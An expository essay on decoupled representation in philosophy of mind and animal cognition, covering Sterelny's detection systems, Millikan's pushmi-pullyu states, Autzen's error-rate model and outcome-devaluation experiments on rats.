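# Decoupled representation as the step from detection systems to thought

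## Reactive control, representation and trying out an action in advance

Decoupled representation is a concept in the philosophy of mind and the study of animal cognition. A representation is an internal state of a creature or machine that stands for something in the world. It is decoupled when it does not depend on a present stimulus or is not tied to one fixed response. Several philosophers hold that an animal starts to think when it has decoupled representations, and that an animal that can only react to what is in front of it does not yet think. Kim Sterelny gave the idea its best-known form in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), which describes grades of representation from simple detection up to states that resemble human beliefs. Some philosophers reject the idea because they think even simple reflexes involve representation, and others because they doubt that cognition needs internal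 representations.

### Reactive control

In reactive control, a present condition triggers a response directly. The usual example is a household thermostat. Older models use a bimetallic strip, which is two thin layers of different metals joined face to face. As the room cools, the metals shrink by different amounts, so the strip bends, and at a set point it closes an electrical contact and starts the furnace. When the room warms up, the strip bends back and breaks the contact. The strip's position controls only this switch, and nothing in the device compares heating with other actions.

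Many animal behaviours have this structure, such as the narrowing of the pupil in bright light. Reactive control can also produce elaborate results, which makes it easy to mistake for something else. Beavers build dams that take months to finish, yet *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (Dennett, 1994) describes an experiment in which a researcher named Wilsson played recordings of running water through loudspeakers, and the beavers plastered the loudspeakers with mud. The sound seems to trigger building whether or not there is a leak to stop. This works well in a river, where the sound of running water nearly always comes from running water. Sterelny calls the simplest arrangement of this kind, in which one specific cue triggers one specific response, a detection system.

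### Representation and error

Whether a thermostat represents the temperature of a room depends on what representing involves. Papineau says in *Teleosemantics* that all representations have truth conditions: each one portrays the world as being a certain way, and so divides the possibilities into those that would make it true and those that would make it false. A representation can therefore be wrong, and correlation alone cannot explain how. Smoke raises the probability of fire, which on a common definition is enough for smoke to carry information about fire, but if there is no fire, the smoke is not in error.

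The most popular repair appeals to function. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, defines the proper function of a type of thing as, roughly, what things of that type have done that explains why they continue to be reproduced. The eyeblink reflex exists because it sometimes keeps foreign matter out of the eye, although many blinks keep out nothing. A thing can therefore fail to perform its function, even most of the time. Misrepresentation is a failure of this sort. States of a certain type have helped their owners when the world was a certain way, and this time the world is not that way. The thermostat's function comes from its designer, who chose the strip because its shape varies with room temperature. If someone puts a lamp next to the strip, it will keep the furnace off in a cold room, which is an error by the standard of the designer's purpose.

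Not everyone accepts that a device or reflex of this kind represents anything. Ganson, in *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*, calls the doubters "chauvinists" and their opponents "liberals". Chauvinists regard the sensory state in a pupil reflex as just a link in a causal chain, and they think that whatever information it carries does not help explain the behaviour. An argument from the philosopher Fred Dretske supports them. Some predators avoid brightly coloured poisonous frogs from birth. If harmless mimics replaced all the poisonous frogs, the colour would no longer carry information about poison, but the predators would still avoid it. Ganson, a liberal, replies that the information explains why the behaviour succeeds when it does. As the share of mimics rises, more of the predators' retreats make them miss a good meal, although nothing has changed in the chain from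 eye to muscle. The reply is convincing about success, but it changes the subject somewhat, since Dretske was asking what produces the behaviour. If the liberals are right, representation begins before decoupling, which would have to mark a later step, such as the beginning of belief.

### States that describe and direct at once

Millikan's account of signalling in animals suggests what might come before belief. It starts from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's observation that the same list of groceries can be used in two ways. Used as a shopping list, it is directive, so if the bag doesn't match the list, the shopper has put the wrong things in the bag. Used as an inventory of what someone has bought, it is descriptive, and a mismatch means the list is wrong. Desires are directive in this sense and beliefs are descriptive. Millikan proposes that some representations are both, and calls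 them "pushmi-pullyu" representations after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

A hen's food call is one of them. When the hen finds food she calls, and her chicks run to the place. The call's function is to bring them there, which gives it a directive content, roughly "come here now and eat". It can perform that function only if there is food, so it also has a descriptive content, roughly "here's food now". A call in a place without food is a misrepresentation. Millikan assumes, reasonably, that the call makes the chicks run directly, without their first forming a belief about where the food is, consulting a desire to eat, and working out that they should go. The honeybee's dance also has both kinds of content, since a single signal gives the location of the nectar and the place to fly to.

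A person's belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet, by contrast, produces no behaviour on its own. Together with a desire to stay dry, it sends the person to the closet. Together with curiosity about whether Susan ever returned the umbrella, it lets the person answer the question without going to look. One belief can serve many desires, but the creature then also needs a way to combine what it believes with what it wants, which philosophers call practical inference. For this reason Millikan treats pushmi-pullyu states as more primitive than beliefs and desires, and denies that they are simply a belief and a desire joined together. She thinks people still have them. A human intention, on her view, probably directs an action and describes the person's future at the same time.

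Ward (2026) sets a stricter standard for directive states, counting one as a representation only if its contribution to an outcome can be separated from any particular behaviour of the system. The directive half of the hen's call would probably not qualify, because it has only a single behaviour to produce.

### What cognition is for

If simple signals work so well, there must be a reason some animal lineages went further. Christensen's *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition* notes that Sterelny's answer builds on a proposal by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. In *Naturalism and teleology*, Godfrey-Smith (1996) calls this proposal the environmental complexity thesis. It holds that the function of cognition is to let an agent cope with the complexity of its surroundings.

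Seth's *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis* defines the terms of the thesis. An environment is complex if it can be in many different states. A thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there, usually through natural selection. The thesis holds that complexity is necessary for cognition, but not that it is sufficient. Godfrey-Smith adds that for cognition to be worth having, things that affect the organism's welfare must vary, and they must be stably related to something the organism can observe. An animal gains nothing by inspecting food that is always safe, but inspection helps if the food is sometimes poisonous and some smell or colour reliably goes with the poison.

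Seth objects that the word "cognition" blurs the line between what an animal does and the mechanism inside it. Complicated behaviour need not have a complicated cause. Herbert Simon imagined an ant crossing a beach with one rule, to turn right when a clump of sand is on its left and left when one is on its right. To an observer too far away to see the clumps, the ant's path would look very complicated. So even if a varied environment favours varied behaviour, the animal need not have any particular kind of internal state. Godfrey-Smith returned to the thesis in 2017 and still saw value in it, though he regretted having tied it to a general opposition between explaining things from the outside and from within.

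### Trying out an action in advance

A varied environment makes mistakes likely, and some mistakes are fatal. One way to avoid them is offline hypothesis testing, which means predicting the results of possible actions or ideas without carrying them out, and choosing based on those predictions. "Offline" can mean cut off from current sensory input, from action, or from both. Here only the separation from action is essential, since an animal could predict how a jump would go while looking at the gap.

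The classic statement of this idea is the psychologist Kenneth Craik's. *The Nature of Explanation* (Craik, 1943) divides reasoning into three steps. An engineer who wants to know whether a bridge will hold translates the bridge into numbers or other symbols, derives further symbols from them, and translates the result back into a claim about the bridge. Machines can do the same. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, calculated the height of the tide at a given place by adding together oscillations of different frequencies. It looked nothing like the sea, but its parts were related to one another in the way the prediction required. A model is useful because it is cheaper, faster or more convenient than the real thing, which is why the designers of the liner *Queen Mary* used one in a tank. Craik hypothesised that nervous systems work on this principle too. An organism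 that carries in its head a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives, pick the best and prepare for situations before they arise. Researchers now often call such a structure a world model. Craik also warned that every model breaks down somewhere because it differs from the thing it imitates, so a trial inside the head can give the wrong answer.

Dennett placed this ability in an evolutionary sequence. "Darwinian" creatures have fixed designs, and natural selection does all the testing. "Skinnerian" creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try out different actions during their lives and repeat the ones that bring rewards. This works well as long as no early error kills them. "Popperian" creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, weed out bad options before acting, which Popper remarked lets our hypotheses "die in our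 stead". Since the creature has not yet acted, Dennett argues, the feedback must come from an "inner environment" with enough information about the outer one that actions rewarded inside would mostly be rewarded in the world.

How many animals count as Popperian depends on how strictly one takes this requirement. In some places Dennett includes fish, because they use information from their surroundings to filter which new behaviours they try. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, objects that this criterion is so weak that classical conditioning would meet it, the kind of learning by which Pavlov's dogs came to expect food at the sound of a bell. He requires that something inside the animal assess the consequences of an action. His criterion is better, because an animal without an internal assessment is only biased towards some actions and does not test them.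 By his standard people qualify, and some mammals and birds might. What exactly offline activity must achieve is then a question for experiments, chiefly on rats.

### Two meanings of "decoupled"

The claim that a Popperian creature needs decoupled states is ambiguous, because "decoupled" has two meanings that apply to different states.

In Sterelny's sense, a state is response-decoupled when it tracks the world without having the function of producing any particular behaviour. The belief about the umbrella is an example. Stich (2004), in *Some Questions from the Not-So-Hostile World*, credits Sterelny with first drawing the distinction clearly, which is a little generous given how close Millikan had come eight years before Sterelny's book.

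A state is stimulus-decoupled when it can become active without anything present or recent prompting it. Gärdenfors (1995), in *Cued and Detached Representations in Animal Cognition*, calls such representations "detached" and contrasts them with "cued" ones. His example is a chimpanzee that walks away from a termite hill, breaks off a twig, strips its leaves and returns to fish for termites with it. The chimpanzee must have had some representation of the finished tool before the tool existed.

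Either property can occur without the other. Someone who looks out of the window and sees that it is raining might close the window, cancel a picnic or do nothing. That state is response-decoupled but not stimulus-decoupled, because the sight of the rain prompted it. For the reverse case, Millikan cites evidence that the honeybee's dance leads other bees to mark the nectar on an inner map, and she notes that if a bee only ever uses the mark to fly to the spot, the mark is still a pushmi-pullyu state. Suppose that the mark could become active again a day later, with no new dance, scent or landmark to revive it. The mark would then be stimulus-decoupled, even though the bee could use it only to fly to the nectar. Real bees may not work like this, but the two definitions allow it.

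Writers do not always distinguish the two senses, and some use the term in other ways. Ganson applies "decoupled" to states that do not depend on one specific stimulus. This is closer to what Sterelny calls robust tracking, which means registering a feature through several cues so that no single cue is needed. Comparative psychologists tend towards the stimulus-decoupled sense when they define cognition. Barton and Barrett report in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* that their colleagues typically define it as the use of internal stand-ins for absent stimuli, but have little agreement on how to show that an animal has any. Behaviour that can be explained by such stand-ins can usually be explained in other ways too.

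Dennett illustrates the difficulty with a child who watches a weaverbird build its nest and then makes an identical one, blade by blade. A film of the two would show the same steps, but what went on in their brains might have very little in common. AI agents, programs that pursue a goal by choosing one action after another, present the same problem. An agent that repairs faulty software at the first attempt may have predicted what several repairs would do and picked the best. It may also have learned from many earlier cases to produce this repair in this sort of situation, without predicting anything. The repaired software looks the same either way. Should the claim that an AI agent tests hypotheses offline rest on how well it performs, or on whether it has decoupled states that it uses to predict outcomes? If it should rest on decoupled states, in which sense must they be decoupled?

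## Sterelny's account: from detection systems to decoupled representation

The central idea of Sterelny's *Thought in a Hostile World* is that thought is a response to threat. Enemies and competitors do direct harm and also make the world harder to know, because they hide, lie and disguise themselves. Sterelny uses this idea to explain how response-decoupled states could have evolved from simple reflexes by small steps, each of which brought a net benefit.

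Sterelny's biological account also bears on folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. Sterelny thinks this practice assumes at least that people have response-decoupled states and states that represent the targets of their actions. If human brains have no such states, folk psychology is wrong about even the rough organization of the mind. Stich found this part of the book puzzling because he knew of no critic of folk psychology who had denied that such states exist. On his charitable reading, Sterelny noticed that both sides had missed the problem of how such states could have evolved, and offered a solution. Read this way, the argument gives a reason to expect decoupled states under certain conditions, but deciding whether a particular species has them requires evidence about that species.

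### Detection systems and their weaknesses

Sterelny begins with a cockroach that runs from the gust of air pushed towards it by a striking toad's head. Autzen (2017), in *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution*, describes the sensors as slender hairs at the rear of the abdomen, which respond to fast air movement and set off the escape. The cockroach does not have to recognise toads, and a person swinging a magazine will also make it run. Browne, in *The Evolution of the Human Mind*, describes ant species that carry their dead out of the nest in response to oleic acid, which a corpse gives off as it decays.

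Such detection systems take few resources to build and run, and they work very well in the right surroundings. In *The Natural History of Desire*, Spurrett (2015) is unsure whether any real animal has one in the strict sense, since some of Sterelny's own examples are more flexible than his definition allows. Spurrett keeps the concept as an idealisation, which seems fair, because Sterelny mainly uses it to ask what a slightly better system would gain.

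A detection system is vulnerable because anything that can produce the cue can trigger the behaviour. Some fireflies find mates by flying towards their species' flash sequence, and predators imitate the sequence to lure and eat them. Ants attack intruders that lack the colony's chemical signals. Parasitic beetles copy those signals, along with the gestures ants use to beg for food, so the ants feed them instead of attacking.

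### Transparent, translucent and hostile environments

Whether an animal can rely on a single cue depends on its environment, and Sterelny distinguishes three kinds. In a transparent environment, the cues an animal can detect correspond simply and reliably to the things that matter to it. A river is transparent to a beaver that builds when it hears running water. In a translucent environment, the correspondence is complicated because things that look or smell alike can matter to the animal in different ways, and vice versa. In a hostile environment, other organisms complicate the correspondence because they gain from misleading the animal, as camouflaged predators and prey do.

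These terms describe a relation between an animal and its surroundings. A meadow could be transparent to a species with a good nose and translucent to a species without one. Even in a hostile environment, cues carry some information, and an animal can benefit from using them more carefully. Browne points out that deceptive mimicry depends on honest signals, since an edible moth gains nothing from the colours of a poisonous one unless those colours usually mean poison.

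Sterelny predicts that in translucent or hostile environments, selection should favour more discriminating control than a detection system provides, but only where the gains outweigh the drawbacks and the lineage has the means to build it. An insect that loses an occasional mating to a false flash may still do better with its simple system than with a brain that takes more energy to build and run. This qualification makes the theory harder to refute, because someone who finds a simple animal in a hostile environment can always say that the drawbacks of better control would have outweighed the gains.

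### Better inputs and broader outputs

A detection system can improve at the input end or at the output end. Improvement at the input end is robust tracking, and Sterelny's example is the reed warbler, a bird whose nests cuckoos lay eggs in. To avoid raising a cuckoo chick, the warbler has to reject cuckoo eggs without throwing out its own. It uses the egg's size, colour and shape, when the egg appeared, and whether a cuckoo has recently been near the nest. It can therefore detect a cuckoo egg of exactly the right colour if the egg appears at the wrong time. In Browne's terms, the animal demands better evidence before it acts, and if one channel fails, it can fall back on the others.

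The warbler still uses all this evidence for a single decision, whether to keep the egg. Autzen therefore groups robust tracking with detection systems, because in both the internal state is tightly linked to behaviour. A warbler could judge eggs very accurately and still use that judgement only to reject them.

Response breadth is an improvement at the output end, where registering something no longer settles what the animal will do. A vervet monkey that has registered a martial eagle may hide, get ready to fight or simply become more alert, depending on circumstances such as its own condition and what else is happening around it. Critics reply that the monkey may only be perceiving finer differences between eagles and responding to each in a fixed way.

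Sterelny's decoupled representations combine the two improvements. They track features of the world but "do not have the function of controlling particular behaviors", which makes them response-decoupled. They need not be stimulus-decoupled, since a vervet might represent eagles only when one is in view.

The blog post *Decoupled Representation* (2005) explains why Sterelny expects response breadth to come with robust tracking. He grants that a single cue could in principle feed a decoupled state, but he thinks this is unlikely to evolve, because single cues are not very reliable and a state that informs many actions will spread its errors to all of them. A firefly misled by a false flash makes one bad approach, whereas a false belief about where the predators are could spoil an animal's choice of where to eat, where to sleep and which way to run.

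Sterelny calls true beliefs a "fuel for success" because a true belief can help an animal with many different actions, including actions it had no use for when it formed the belief. Natural selection can therefore favour accurate belief-like states even though they produce no behaviour on their own. This flexibility also allows for practical inference, which Millikan's pushmi-pullyu states do not need.

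Sterelny describes decoupling as "nothing but very broad-banded response" rather than an extra ingredient that appears suddenly. It comes in degrees, depending on how many uses an animal has for a given piece of information. The theory is therefore gradual, as an evolutionary theory should be, but it leaves no obvious point at which a state becomes belief-like.

### Why Sterelny thinks decoupled states came late

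Sterelny considers spatial knowledge and knowledge of causes as candidates for decoupled representation. According to Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, Sterelny finds no clear evidence that either supports a broad range of behaviour in most animals. This may be surprising for spatial knowledge, since any animal that finds its way around has some, and a mental map would seem to serve feeding, hiding and finding mates equally well. Sterelny conjectures that fully decoupled representation may have begun only when great apes started to keep track of what other apes know and want.

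Sterelny's treatment of rats shows how strict his standard for decoupled representation is. The psychologist Tony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food. They stopped pressing if food arrived just as often when they had not pressed, so they were sensitive to whether pressing made a difference. But when a brief flash came before each of the extra deliveries, the rats learned to press, apparently because they attributed the extra food to the flash and the rest to the lever. This is an impressive sensitivity to causes, but Sterelny replies that the rats have been shown to use what they know only to press levers, so the experiments give no evidence of a decoupled representation.

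Papineau agrees with this verdict, but it establishes little. The experiments did not offer the rats a second use for their causal knowledge, so they cannot show that the rats would have failed to find one. On Sterelny's criterion, researchers have to test the same piece of information in several different tasks before they can say that an animal lacks decoupled states.

Social life is a plausible place for such states to appear. Other members of a group are among the things most likely to mislead an animal, and what one of them knows or intends could bear on whether to fight, share, follow or keep quiet. Social life therefore meets both of the theory's conditions, a hostile environment and a wide range of useful responses. But the late date is hard to reconcile with the vervets, which are monkeys and not apes, as Papineau observes. If a vervet can respond to an eagle in three different ways,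 it already has some degree of decoupling.

Christensen goes much further. He argues that decoupled representation, as Sterelny defines it, is found throughout the multicellular animals and does not capture what is distinctive of belief. In a thesis on the first part of the book, Walmsley (2022) defends Sterelny and holds that the account needs no major revision, but concedes that Sterelny says little about the continuity between his simple and complex systems, and that real behaviour often involves continuous coordination in which input and output are hard to separate. These concessions matter more for dating decoupling than for explaining its mechanism. If decoupling grows by degrees, a claim that it arose late must mean that a high degree of it arose late, and Sterelny gives no figure for how high.

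### Why desire has a different history

Sterelny denies that beliefs and desires evolved side by side and for the same reasons. One might expect them to have done so, because beliefs produce action only together with desires, and an animal with many possible responses must somehow choose among them. In *The Evolution of Agency and Other Essays* (2001), he had treated response breadth as a precondition for the evolution of preference. By 2003 he was arguing that a wide range of responses does not by itself create a need for preferences.

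Sterelny's argument depends on the difference between an animal's surroundings and its own body. He uses "preferences" to mean representations of how the animal wants the outside world to be, which let it work out how to bring that about. Drives, such as thirst, signal that the body is out of healthy balance. Predators and rivals can gain by deceiving an animal, but its organs cannot, because they all share in its reproductive success. Selection should therefore make the body's signals clearer and the systems that read them more efficient. As a result, the internal environment tends to be transparent, which allows simple control to work. Sterelny asks what an animal would gain by acting on a preference about drinks when it already feels thirst.

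When drives conflict, Sterelny thinks a "built-in motivational hierarchy" often determines which takes priority, much as the roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots from layers of simple control. He allows that hominids, and perhaps a few other species, also have real preferences. Preferences free motivation from immediate reward, can be ranked and learned, and let an animal deal with needs its ancestors never had. He thinks the change from drives to preferences is probably incomplete even in people. He concludes that everyday talk of preferences does not even roughly match the machinery that controls human action, a much harsher verdict than he gives on belief.

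Spurrett accepts most of the story about belief but rejects this part. He argues that the inside of a body can be translucent even though nothing in it is hostile. Artificial sweeteners, for example, activate receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar. Temperature is even harder to track, because the body has separate receptors for cold and heat and distributes them unevenly. Cold receptors outnumber warmth receptors by about eight to one on the human nose and about four to one on the cheeks and chin, while the lips have almost no cold receptors. An overall signal of a person's warmth has to combine these sources, which is robust tracking directed inwards. More sensors would help, but they take energy to build and run.

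Spurrett also argues that even perfect internal signals of an animal's needs would not tell it how to meet them. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer, and an accurate signal of cold does not tell it which to choose. Each option also has several advantages and drawbacks. Food supplies water as well as energy, but getting it takes time and may involve passing a predator, and being eaten once is far worse than being slightly hungry many times. Similarly, chess players can see the whole board and still find it hard to know what to do. A fixed ranking of drives would not solve the problem, because it would be as rigid and exploitable as the detection systems that Sterelny criticises elsewhere. This seems to me Spurrett's best argument, because it uses Sterelny's own reasoning about response breadth.

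Spurrett also thinks that Sterelny uses the wrong criterion for desire. He proposes that the core of the ordinary notion is strength of motivation, meaning that an agent does whichever of two incompatible actions it wants more. That requires a general sensitivity to the rewards of different actions, which many animals could have without representing distant goals. Spurrett sees working out means to ends as mainly an achievement of representation. The animal simulates how one situation would lead to another and evaluates the results with the same sensitivity to reward that it uses in real experience. This is close to offline hypothesis testing, and it implies that such testing requires valuing predicted outcomes as well as predicting them. But Spurrett concedes that means-end reasoning is probably rare in other animals and patchy in people.

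Papineau doubts that the line between drives and preferences is sharp. Sterelny says that preferences can aim at changes in the outside world, but so can the male sex drive, whose target is to impregnate a female and not just to lower a hormone level. Many birds and mammals, not only apes, learn new wants. An animal that regularly passes a landmark on its way to food, for example, comes to value passing the landmark. Sterelny also cites sparrows that call others to join them at a risky feeding site, which shows hunger and fear working together, but Papineau would expect any animal to combine motives whenever the resulting behaviours are compatible. He concludes that people want more kinds of things than other animals do because they can represent more kinds of things.

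### Error rates and Autzen's model

Sterelny makes one claim precise enough to check with arithmetic. A system that detects predators can raise a false alarm (a false positive), which wastes some energy, or miss a predator (a false negative), which may be fatal. Sterelny infers that selection can favour a mechanism with a higher error rate, as long as its errors are the less harmful kind. He conjectures that this holds only for states that drive one specific behaviour. When a state informs many behaviours, there is no reason to accept more of one kind of error to avoid the other, so selection should favour the more reliable mechanism.

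Autzen tests the claim with a model in which each animal meets a predator, or does not, independently of the others. In the simplest version, the animal flees whenever its internal state registers a predator and otherwise goes on feeding. Let p be the probability that a predator is present, m the rate of misses and f the rate of false alarms. The expected fitness W of a mechanism is then:

W = p × [(1 − m) × V(flee, predator) + m × V(stay, predator)] + (1 − p) × [f × V(flee, no predator) + (1 − f) × V(stay, no predator)]

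Each V is the payoff of an action in a situation. Autzen sets it at 1 for fleeing from a predator or staying when there is none, 0.5 for fleeing needlessly, and 0.1 for staying when a predator is there. He then compares two mechanisms with opposite error rates.

| | False alarms | Misses | Fitness, predator present 50% of the time | Fitness, predator present 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
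| Mechanism 1 | 5% | 10% | 0.943 | 0.974 |
| Mechanism 2 | 10% | 5% | 0.953 | 0.950 |

For mechanism 1, the average payoff is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 when a predator is present, and 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.975 when none is. For mechanism 2, the averages are 0.955 and 0.95. If predators are present half the time, mechanism 2 does better, as Sterelny would expect, because it makes fewer misses, the more harmful error. If they are present 1% of the time, mechanism 1 does better, although a miss does as much harm as before. With these payoffs, the two mechanisms tie when predators are present about 36% of the time.

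Autzen concludes that Sterelny's claim, stated in general terms, involves the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how common something is. A harmful error matters little if the occasion for it almost never arises. Autzen suggests that one way to repair the claim is to add the condition that predators are present exactly as often as they are absent, since the claim then holds. Base rates still matter if a danger strikes the whole population at once, as a flood might, although the right measure of fitness is then the average of the logarithm of the payoff.

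The base rate also affects how often a detection system is right. Suppose the cockroach's hairs have the error rates of mechanism 1. If predators are present 1% of the time, more than four in five of its escapes are false alarms. If predators are present half the time, only about one in twenty is a false alarm, even though the insect's sensors and behaviour are the same.

Autzen then loosens the link between state and behaviour. In this version, the animal's behaviour depends partly on background information (whatever else it notices and knows), so registering a predator makes some form of avoidance more likely but does not guarantee it. He shows that if two mechanisms differ only in their rate of misses, the one with fewer misses has the higher fitness. To this extent he vindicates Sterelny's conjecture that selection favours reliable mechanisms for decoupled states.

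The vindication is weaker than it sounds, and the formula shows why. Let a be the probability that the animal takes avoiding action when its state registers a predator, and b the probability that it does so when its state registers none. Reducing the rate of misses by an amount d then raises fitness by:

d × p × (a − b) × [V(flee, predator) − V(stay, predator)]

With a tight link, a is 1 and b is 0. If predators are present half the time, cutting misses from 10% to 5% is then worth 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.0225. If a falls to 0.8 and b rises to 0.2, the same improvement is worth only 0.0135. If a and b are equal, the state makes no difference to what the animal does, and better accuracy is worth nothing. Selection therefore favours reliability under a tight link too. Autzen finds that this pressure weakens as the link loosens, which counts against the view that decoupling is what makes accuracy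 useful.

The answer also depends on what "reliable" means. Autzen counts one mechanism as more reliable than another only if it does better on one kind of error and no worse on the other, which leaves mechanisms 1 and 2 unranked. If reliability meant having the fewest misses, regardless of false alarms, selection could favour the less reliable mechanism. In one of his examples, a mechanism with 6% misses and 5% false alarms beats one with 5% misses and 50% false alarms, by 0.81 to 0.75.

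Sterelny could reply that the model leaves out most of what makes decoupling useful. Autzen gives every avoiding response the same payoff in a given situation, so background information makes the animal less predictable but never helps it choose a better response. But a vervet presumably benefits from hiding from one eagle and only watching another. In the model, the state also only helps the animal avoid predators, whereas a fuel for success is supposed to have many uses.

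*Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* (Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, 2024) models an animal whose senses and threshold for fleeing both evolve, with a fitness penalty for better senses. The model weights the penalty for each error by how often the occasion for it arises, which avoids the base-rate fallacy. The animal's bias towards one kind of error then depends on the difference between the two weighted penalties, while the accuracy of its senses depends on their sum. This suggests what would happen if one state informed two decisions, with misses the more harmful error in one and false alarms in the other. The differences would tend to cancel, but the benefits of accuracy would add up, which is roughly what Sterelny conjectured. However, Turner and colleagues leave the trade-offs between tasks to future theory, so the argument is promising but has not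 yet been worked out in a model.

### Whether Sterelny has changed his mind

Sterelny's clearest change of view comes in the last pages of the 2003 book. Stich reports that Sterelny once believed evolution could vindicate, fairly directly, the idea that representation is a single natural relation between a state and the world. By then he thinks there are many such relations, and doubts that they belong to one kind. A vervet's state may therefore be connected to an eagle in a different way than a person's belief is connected to an umbrella. Sterelny does not think this ruins folk psychology, just as biology would not collapse if "species" meant one thing for plants and another for animals.

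In *Charting control-space*, a comment on the philosopher Susan Hurley, Sterelny rejects a simple division between intentional agents and stimulus-response creatures. This fits his account of intermediate grades. He also doubts that folk psychology has the right concepts for describing the cases in between.

*Content, Control and Display* (2015) shifts the focus to human beings. Sterelny argues that people came to interpret one another because, in the human lineage, representations had come to control behaviour in much more complex ways, with support from resources outside the head. People gained from detecting how others controlled their own behaviour and, because they cooperated, from displaying their own beliefs and intentions. These signals later helped hold people to the beliefs and intentions they had displayed, which made them more predictable over time. The paper's abstract does not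 withdraw the earlier account of decoupled representation, but it gives cooperation a larger part than the threat of deception in explaining human thought.

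## Objections to defining belief-like states by the range of responses

Sterelny measures how belief-like a state is mainly by how many different behaviours it can lead to. Critics argue that a range of responses reveals little about the state behind them, and they use his own example of a vervet monkey that can respond to a martial eagle in three ways.

### One eagle or three

Sterelny mentions the objection in a footnote and credits it to Matteo Mameli and Godfrey-Smith. As Papineau explains it, the monkey may have three finer states, for an eagle close by, in the middle distance and far away, each with its own fixed response, instead of a single state that registers "martial eagle" and leads to three behaviours. Its behaviour would look the same, but it would have three detection systems and no decoupled representation.

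Sterelny replies that the representation of a martial eagle, regardless of its distance, still has no response of its own. He is right if any eagle activates the same state in the monkey, and information about distance then determines what the monkey does. But if the three detectors have nothing in common, "martial eagle" is only the observer's label for them. Counting behaviours cannot distinguish these cases, but testing how the monkey learns might. Suppose a monkey learned only from distant eagles that eagles avoid a certain thicket. If it then ran to the thicket when an eagle was close, its near and far responses would seem to depend on a common state.

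The objection applies well beyond eagles. Whenever an animal's response to one thing depends on something else it has noticed, a critic can combine the two into a more detailed state with a single response. Even human beliefs start to lose their response breadth if they are described in enough detail. The belief that it is raining leads to many behaviours, but the belief that it is raining in through the bedroom window may lead to only one.

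### Different motives instead of different responses

Papineau proposes a criterion that extra detail cannot undermine. He defines a motivational state as one whose function is to produce some definite effect, such as food, warmth or music. The function of a belief-like state is to inform whichever motive is active about the circumstances, and so about which response will achieve that motive's end, rather than to produce an effect of its own. For example, an animal that recognises a fruit tree will shelter in its shade when it wants to cool down and climb it when it is hungry. The tree may look exactly the same both times, so describing what the animal sees in more detail does not explain the difference in its behaviour.

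Defining belief-like states by the range of responses depends on a clean division between motives and information. Sterelny's drives blur that division because hunger also signals the state of the body. A critic could say that the animal registers "fruit tree and low energy" and then climbs in a fixed way. Papineau's definition allows the reply that hunger has the function of getting food and does not merely report a shortage. But this reply depends on the function of hunger, which is harder to observe than the climbing.

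The fruit tree also shows how easily an observer can credit an animal with too much. The sight of shadow may send the animal to the shade and the sight of fruit may make it climb, in which case each response comes from a separate detection system. This would not meet the criterion, which requires a single state to serve more than one motive. Frogs seem to work this way. They use one kind of visual information to strike at prey, another to steer around obstacles, and a third to jump away from looming threats. Damage to a frog's visual system can disrupt one of these abilities and spare another.

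Papineau still expects belief-like states to be more widespread than Sterelny does. In his view, an animal has them as soon as it can use one perception for two purposes, which does not require tracking what its companions know or want.

### Two ways to learn to press a lever

Much of the relevant evidence comes from instrumental learning, in which an animal learns from rewards which actions to perform. In stimulus-response learning, the reward strengthens a link between a stimulus and a response, but the animal does not register that the response produces the reward. The result is much like a detection system, and Spurrett notes that Sterelny allows for detection systems acquired during an animal's life. In response-outcome learning, the animal also registers which outcome the response produces.

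Suppose two rats have earned food by pressing a lever whenever a bell rings. On Papineau's account, a rat that has learned only the stimulus-response link will press at every bell, hungry or not, while a rat that has learned that pressing brings food will press only when it wants food. If the second rat also learned to pull a chain at the bell when thirsty, its perception of the bell would guide two behaviours under two motives, and that perception would be belief-like by his criterion.

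Papineau adds that stimulus-response learning can arguably produce response breadth in Sterelny's sense. An animal could learn one response to a distant fruit tree and another to a near one without registering what either response achieves. This repeats the eagle problem and is a good reason to prefer the motivational criterion, which excludes such an animal.

### Making the reward worthless

To find out which kind of learning has taken place, researchers can make the reward less desirable after training, a method called outcome devaluation. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes a classic example from Adams and Dickinson (1981). Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then repeatedly made one group ill with lithium chloride after feeding them the pellets,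 until the rats ate fewer of them. A second group had the pellets and the illness at separate times. When the rats returned to the lever, the first group pressed less than the second. No pellets arrived during this test, so the rats could not have discovered by pressing that the lever now produced something unpleasant. The natural explanation is that they had learned during training that pressing produced the pellets.

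The 2005 study tested this more closely with sixteen thirsty rats. Half learned to pull a chain and then press a lever, and half learned the reverse order. After training with water as the reward, they had one 30-minute session in which the sequence earned a sucrose solution. Eight rats received lithium chloride immediately afterwards. The other eight received it six hours later, a delay that left the sucrose's value intact in earlier experiments. The next day, all the rats had 30 minutes with the lever and chain but no reward.

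The rats whose illness had been immediate performed the second action, the one closest to the sucrose, less often than the others. The F statistic, which compares the difference between groups with the variation within them, was 11.9. With groups of this size, anything above about 4.6 is significant. There was no detectable difference in the first action, for which F was below 1. The groups had worked at similar rates during the sucrose session, when the rats that were about to fall ill performed the first action 5.8 times a minute and the second 6.9 times, against 5.5 and 6.5 for the others.

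In a second experiment, all the rats fell ill immediately after the sucrose session. Half of them then tasted sucrose again before the test, while the rest tasted water. Tasting the sucrose again reduced the first action but had no effect on the second. Balleine and colleagues conclude that different processes control the two actions. A Pavlovian process, based on associations between signals and rewards, influences the second action, which is closest to the reward. The first action depends on the value the rat has learned from its own experience of the sucrose, and the rat has to taste the sucrose again to learn that this value has changed.

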